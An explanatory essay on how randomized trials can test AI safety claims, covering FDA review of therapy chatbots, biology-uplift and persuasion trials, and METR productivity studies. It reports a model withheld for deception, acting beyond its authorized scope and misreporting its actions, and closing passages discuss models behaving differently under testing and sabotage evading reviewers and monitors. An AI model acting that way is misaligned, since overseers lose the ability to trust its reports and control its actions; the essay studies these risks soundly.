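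The briefing describes randomized trials with a sham or active control as the usual design, because many people in behavioral health studies improve on a placebo. The control should match the device in everything except its therapeutic element, including the time people spend on it, and should keep participants blinded. Few trials of mental health chatbots come close to this design.

On November 6, 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence it should want for a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that members wanted comparison groups other than waitlists, few exclusions, and outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as daily functioning and how often the device misses a safety event. They also said testing should start under clinicians' supervision.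 For a nonprescription chatbot that diagnoses and treats people by itself, they wanted extensive data from randomized trials, and for use in children, they wanted large pediatric trials.

Speakers at the meeting disagreed about how to evaluate products that keep changing. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, wanted randomized trials for new devices of this kind but thought it nearly impossible to evaluate a system that changes constantly. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team built Therabot, thought developers should do the continuous testing themselves while the FDA audits how they do it. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, proposed that any new therapeutic strategy that emerges in a chatbot should have its own trial. Her standard would require a new trial if a chatbot started challenging patients' accounts of their quarrels, but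 not if a faster model delivered the same therapy.

The FDA already has a procedure for such cases, the predetermined change control plan. In it, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the agency authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. The briefing describes these plans as particularly useful for adaptive algorithms. It lists what reviewers would look at, including how specific the plan is, what limits apply to automatic updates, and how the company will track performance and inform users. A plan for a therapy chatbot might allow wording changes that pass an offline test, but require a randomized comparison with the current version before any change to how the chatbot handles conflict. The plan couldn't cover unforeseen behavior, which retraining a language model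 often produces.

Since the meeting, the agency has mostly asked questions. On August 18, 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices that sought views on evaluation before release and monitoring afterward. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the paper drew hundreds of comments. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes legal experts' doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Other steps point toward lighter rules before release. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) describes revised guidance that eases oversight of some wellness products and decision-support software. In September, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) reported that medical AI would be able to reach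 patients first, with its safety proven later. In *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, the app maker Adam Moen (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the agency's list of AI-enabled devices as of September 29, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition.

A New York law on companion chatbots, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a published protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and, for users known to be minors, regular reminders to take a break. From July 2027, it also requires companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could be good or bad, and neither law requires a trial to find out which. Under these laws,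 companies can no longer withhold a mandatory reminder from a comparison group, though they could still randomize its wording.

Requirements to show a benefit largely don't apply to general-purpose assistants. The chair of the FDA committee said at the start of the meeting that it would not focus on broadly available AI tools. A company may therefore need a randomized trial to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but not to offer an assistant that talks to over a million people a week about suicide, as long as it doesn't intend the assistant as a treatment. Makers of wellness products also have an interest in avoiding these requirements. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI urged the committee to affirm that products such as Ash can remain low-risk under the existing rules. Companies that say an update helps distressed users face little pressure from device regulators to prove it.

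### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorized scope and one of reporting the actions it took (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra that could block a model even from internal use, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists testing and close monitoring inside the company as a stage before release.

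No user had to come to harm for this evidence to be good enough. If p is the probability that a model's flaws would do serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and B is what users would gain from a harmless release, then holding the model back is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B / (B + H).

If the harm would be nine times as large as the gain, a probability of harm above 10% is enough to justify acting before a trial. Offline tests can easily justify a suspicion that strong, particularly when the flaw is in the model's own conduct, such as misreporting what it did. Waiting for a trial would expose people to the suspected harm in order to measure it.

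Holding a model back can also harm users, because they keep the old version in the meantime. If the new one would have answered people in crisis better, the delay hurts some of them. The formula includes that loss in B, and for an update that fixes a dangerous fault, B can be large enough to favor release on offline evidence alone.

A suspicion or a reasonable guess is not enough to support a claim that users are better off. If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed both evaluations, OpenAI would have had better grounds for releasing it, but still would not have known whether the people who used it were better off.

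## Using trial methods for other safety claims

Companies also make claims of no harm, for example that a new model doesn't help novices with dangerous laboratory work or doesn't shift voters' opinions. To show that an update helped its users, a company needs a trial sensitive enough to detect the benefit. But if it can support a claim of no harm by reporting "no significant difference", a weak trial works in its favor, because a trial with ten people will almost never find a significant difference, even if the model does cause harm.

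### How to show that a difference is small

An equivalence trial reverses the usual burden of proof. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin Δ, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large unless the data rule it out. To show equivalence, the whole confidence interval must lie between −Δ and Δ.

A non-inferiority trial applies the same test in only one direction. To show that a model adds no meaningful risk, researchers have to rule out an increase in harm of Δ or more, but they don't have to rule out a decrease. Spotify uses non-inferiority tests for its guardrail metrics.

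In a hypothetical trial, people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. 10% of those with only web search succeed, compared with 11% of those who also have a chatbot. The researchers set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance.

| People per group | Measured increase | 95% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Increase of 5 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 point | −5.0 to 7.0 | No | No |
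| 2,000 | 1 point | −0.9 to 2.9 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 1 point | 0.4 to 1.6 | Yes | Yes |

The measured increase is the same in each trial, but the smallest trial fails because its interval extends to 7 points. The largest trial passes even though it shows a significant difference. The chatbot does help people with the task, but by less than the researchers had decided to tolerate.

If p is the success rate and δ the true increase, a non-inferiority trial with 80% power needs about

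n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / (Δ − δ)²

people per group. In the example, that is 576 people if the chatbot has no effect and about 940 if it adds one point.

The margin is a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, so a company shouldn't set it alone. Five points in the example would mean 50% more successes, which might be tolerable for a minor nuisance but not for a weapon. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a persuasion experiment in which the researchers preregistered the smallest effect they cared about. Models not instructed to argue a side had no detectable effect on people's views, and the confidence interval excluded that smallest effect. Models explicitly instructed to argue a side were much more persuasive.

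Sloppy work makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. If half the participants never open the chatbot, a true increase of 6 points looks like 3. An intention-to-treat analysis includes these people, which is cautious when a company claims a benefit but not when it claims an absence of harm. Researchers should therefore also report results for those who followed the protocol, although that comparison is no longer fully randomized.

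Small increases can add up over a series of models that each pass a trial, as with flattery in A/B tests, so researchers should compare every model with the same reference, such as web search alone.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with basic laboratory tasks. The question matters for safety because a model that teaches such skills might also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on the tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used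 AI.

The primary outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This result doesn't rule out that the models added meaningful risk. The interval is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the upper end would mean about 17% succeed with it. Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a benefit from AI, not to rule one out. The trial would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of a doubling but passed one with a margin of a tripling, so researchers have to set the margin before they see the data.

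A trial to rule out a doubling of that starting rate would need about 460 people per group, assuming AI made no difference. Ruling out a 25% relative increase would take about 4,500 per group. Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

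Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks, though not significantly. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones too. After the fact, the researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

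Hong and colleagues conclude that the models offered a modest benefit and warn against treating the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk, which seems right. The trial is fair evidence against a dramatic effect of mid-2025 models on novices like the participants, but today's models are far more capable. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since they had four hours of training and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to analyze.

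With so few successes in either group, the trial may also have been unable to detect useful help from any source. A third group with an experienced tutor would have made the result easier to interpret. If tutoring had tripled the success rate while AI left it unchanged, the AI result would have been much more reassuring.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A trial of political persuasion had a third group that served this purpose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

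Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The larger effect shows that people could change their minds about this policy and that the survey could detect it, so the covert chatbot's small effect wasn't due to an insensitive test.

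If the groups were equal in size and the analysis did not adjust for people's earlier views, the interval for the covert effect would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for those views would narrow it. Either way, covert persuasion was much weaker than open persuasion, but it may still be too strong to ignore, since some elections are decided by less than a percentage point.

Experiments that put people into persuasive conversations have produced more worrying results. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations and found AI more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. AI was also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. Its main advantage seems to have been how much information it could supply quickly. After coaching, the human experts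 could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length.

The two studies are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured what AI can do once someone is in a persuasive conversation, whereas the covert chatbot study depended on the policy coming up. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good argument about ordinary chatbot use, but it is less convincing for a campaign that pays people to talk to its chatbot or contacts voters directly, which the trial did not test.

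### Developers who thought AI made them faster

Trials can also test claims about how much AI speeds up work. These claims matter for safety because AI that accelerates AI research could leave less time to test each new model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an early trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. It randomly assigned each of their tasks to be done with or without AI tools, then compared how long the tasks took.

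| | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the 2025 trial | 24% less | |
| Developers' estimate after it | 20% less | |
| Measured in the 2025 trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Later trial, returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Later trial, new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

AI slowed the developers down, but they still believed afterward that it had saved them time, so a survey would have got the direction of the effect wrong. In the laboratory trial, participants without AI became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it came to find it less helpful.

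The slowdown measured in 2025 is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, but considers the results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

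This attrition happens before randomization. Comparing the submitted tasks can still be fair, but the trial misses tasks on which AI would save the most time. Some developers also didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, which can bias even that comparison. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one.

One remedy is to give everyone AI and randomize which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster, with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which is a 1.8-times speedup. With this design, nobody has to give up AI and participants can't choose an easier task. But it compares only two models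 on one task, so it can't show how much either speeds up research as a whole.

Saving time on a task also differs from producing more value, because people may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR therefore asked about value and speed separately in a May 2026 survey. The answers are still self-reports, and the 2025 trial gives good reason to treat them cautiously.

### What to report

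The laboratory trial shows why preregistration and a named primary outcome matter outside medicine. A company wanting to reassure people could quote the completion rates for the core sequence, 5.2% and 6.6%, while a critic could quote one task on which, among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (p = .025). Both comparisons are in the paper, but only the first was the primary outcome. Researchers who want to claim no added risk should also preregister the margin.

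Hong and colleagues also report what happened to everyone they randomized. Of the 153 participants, 128 met the attendance rule, 64 in each group, and the main analysis counts the other 25 as not having succeeded. A useful account of METR's second trial would have to start before randomization, with the developers who declined and, as far as possible, the tasks that developers withheld.

Researchers should count harms in each group even in trials of usefulness. Some developers in METR's trial said that the quality of their code and the number of tests they wrote differed depending on whether they used AI. A trial that measured only time could therefore favor a tool that let people finish worse work sooner. In a persuasion trial, researchers would similarly check how many people in each group came away believing something false.

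Readers also need to know exactly which system a trial tested. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, set out CONSORT-AI, an extension of the standard checklist for reporting randomized trials. One item is to state which version of the algorithm was used. Trials published since then have followed most of the checklist but have often left out the version.

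The omission matters because some models are more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. A trial of "a leading chatbot" could therefore make AI look more or less dangerous depending on which chatbot the researchers picked.

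A model's name may not be enough to identify what was tested either, since a company can change the system prompt, memory or safeguards without changing the name. Hong and colleagues report that their models ran without safety classifiers and that participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through the study. Their results therefore apply to a set of models that changed during the study and lacked some of the protections ordinary users would encounter.

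Finally, outsiders need a way to check the work. METR published the data from both developer trials, so others can reanalyze them. In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician generated the random assignment from a public source of random numbers, using times registered in advance, so that others could detect tampering. A company could do the same for its own trials at almost no cost.

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on confidential information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR had negotiated the right to disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The report also lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers can't fully check the conclusions, but they know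 where they are relying on METR's judgment. A similar agreement would suit a trial that used private conversations or dangerous material.

### Claims that trials cannot settle

Researchers can use trials to test some of the steps in an argument about catastrophic risk. They can't use a catastrophe such as a pandemic as the trial's outcome, because no ethics committee would approve it and such events are far too rare to count. For a novice to cause a biological catastrophe with AI's help, the model has to supply useful knowledge, and the novice has to turn it into practical skill, obtain equipment and avoid being stopped. The laboratory trial used harmless materials to test the step from knowledge to skill.

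AI may have a large effect on a whole process even if its effect on one step is small. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three steps, the overall chance rises by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so their estimate doesn't cover any help AI might give with those. Trials with novices can't show how much a model would help an expert.

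Deliberate attackers create another problem, because a trial estimates an average and an attacker may need only one success. With invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people each try to misuse a model and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a new model raises each person's chance to 0.2%, the figure becomes 86%. A trial would need about 24,000 people per group to detect that change, and its average result for ordinary volunteers would still be a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do.

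Attackers adapt, so if a company releases a safeguard because it stopped 95% of the attacks in a trial, people will look for attacks that were not in the trial and share the ones that work. A trial can test whether one safeguard takes longer to defeat than another. Researchers could randomly assign skilled testers to the two safeguards, pay them for every success, and let them learn from one another. They would have to repeat the trial as new techniques appeared.

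Effects on a whole society are hard to measure with a randomized trial because the comparison group lives in the same society. Suppose chatbots directly shift their users' opinions by 1 point. News coverage and conversations with friends then spread the change, which shifts everyone's opinions, including users', by 3 points. Opinion moves by 4 points among users and 3 among everyone else, so a trial comparing the two groups would measure an effect of only 1 point. Randomizing whole towns would capture the effect of conversations between neighbors, but not of changes in national news or in how parties campaign.

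Observation has to fill part of this gap. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, its effects on politics should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This is a useful challenge to predictions based on trials that assign people to talk to a chatbot. But there is no comparable society without chatbots, so a gradual shift in opinion would be easy to miss or to attribute to something else. Trials can still test whether people encounter persuasive chatbots in ordinary use, whether they change their minds, and whether they pass their new views on to friends.

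A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test is harder to evaluate with a trial. Random assignment makes the groups of people comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the model will behave the same way after the trial. Even a trial conducted during ordinary product use won't reveal misbehavior that would occur only in circumstances the trial doesn't include, such as when the model controls a company's servers.

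The people who supervise the model are easier to study. A company might argue that if its AI sabotaged software, a human reviewer would catch it. Researchers could give reviewers a set of programs, some with planted sabotage, and randomly assign half the reviewers to use a monitoring tool. They would compare how much sabotage each group found and how often the group raised false alarms. The result would apply to sabotage like the planted examples, but a model trying to avoid detection might use a method that nobody had thought to plant.
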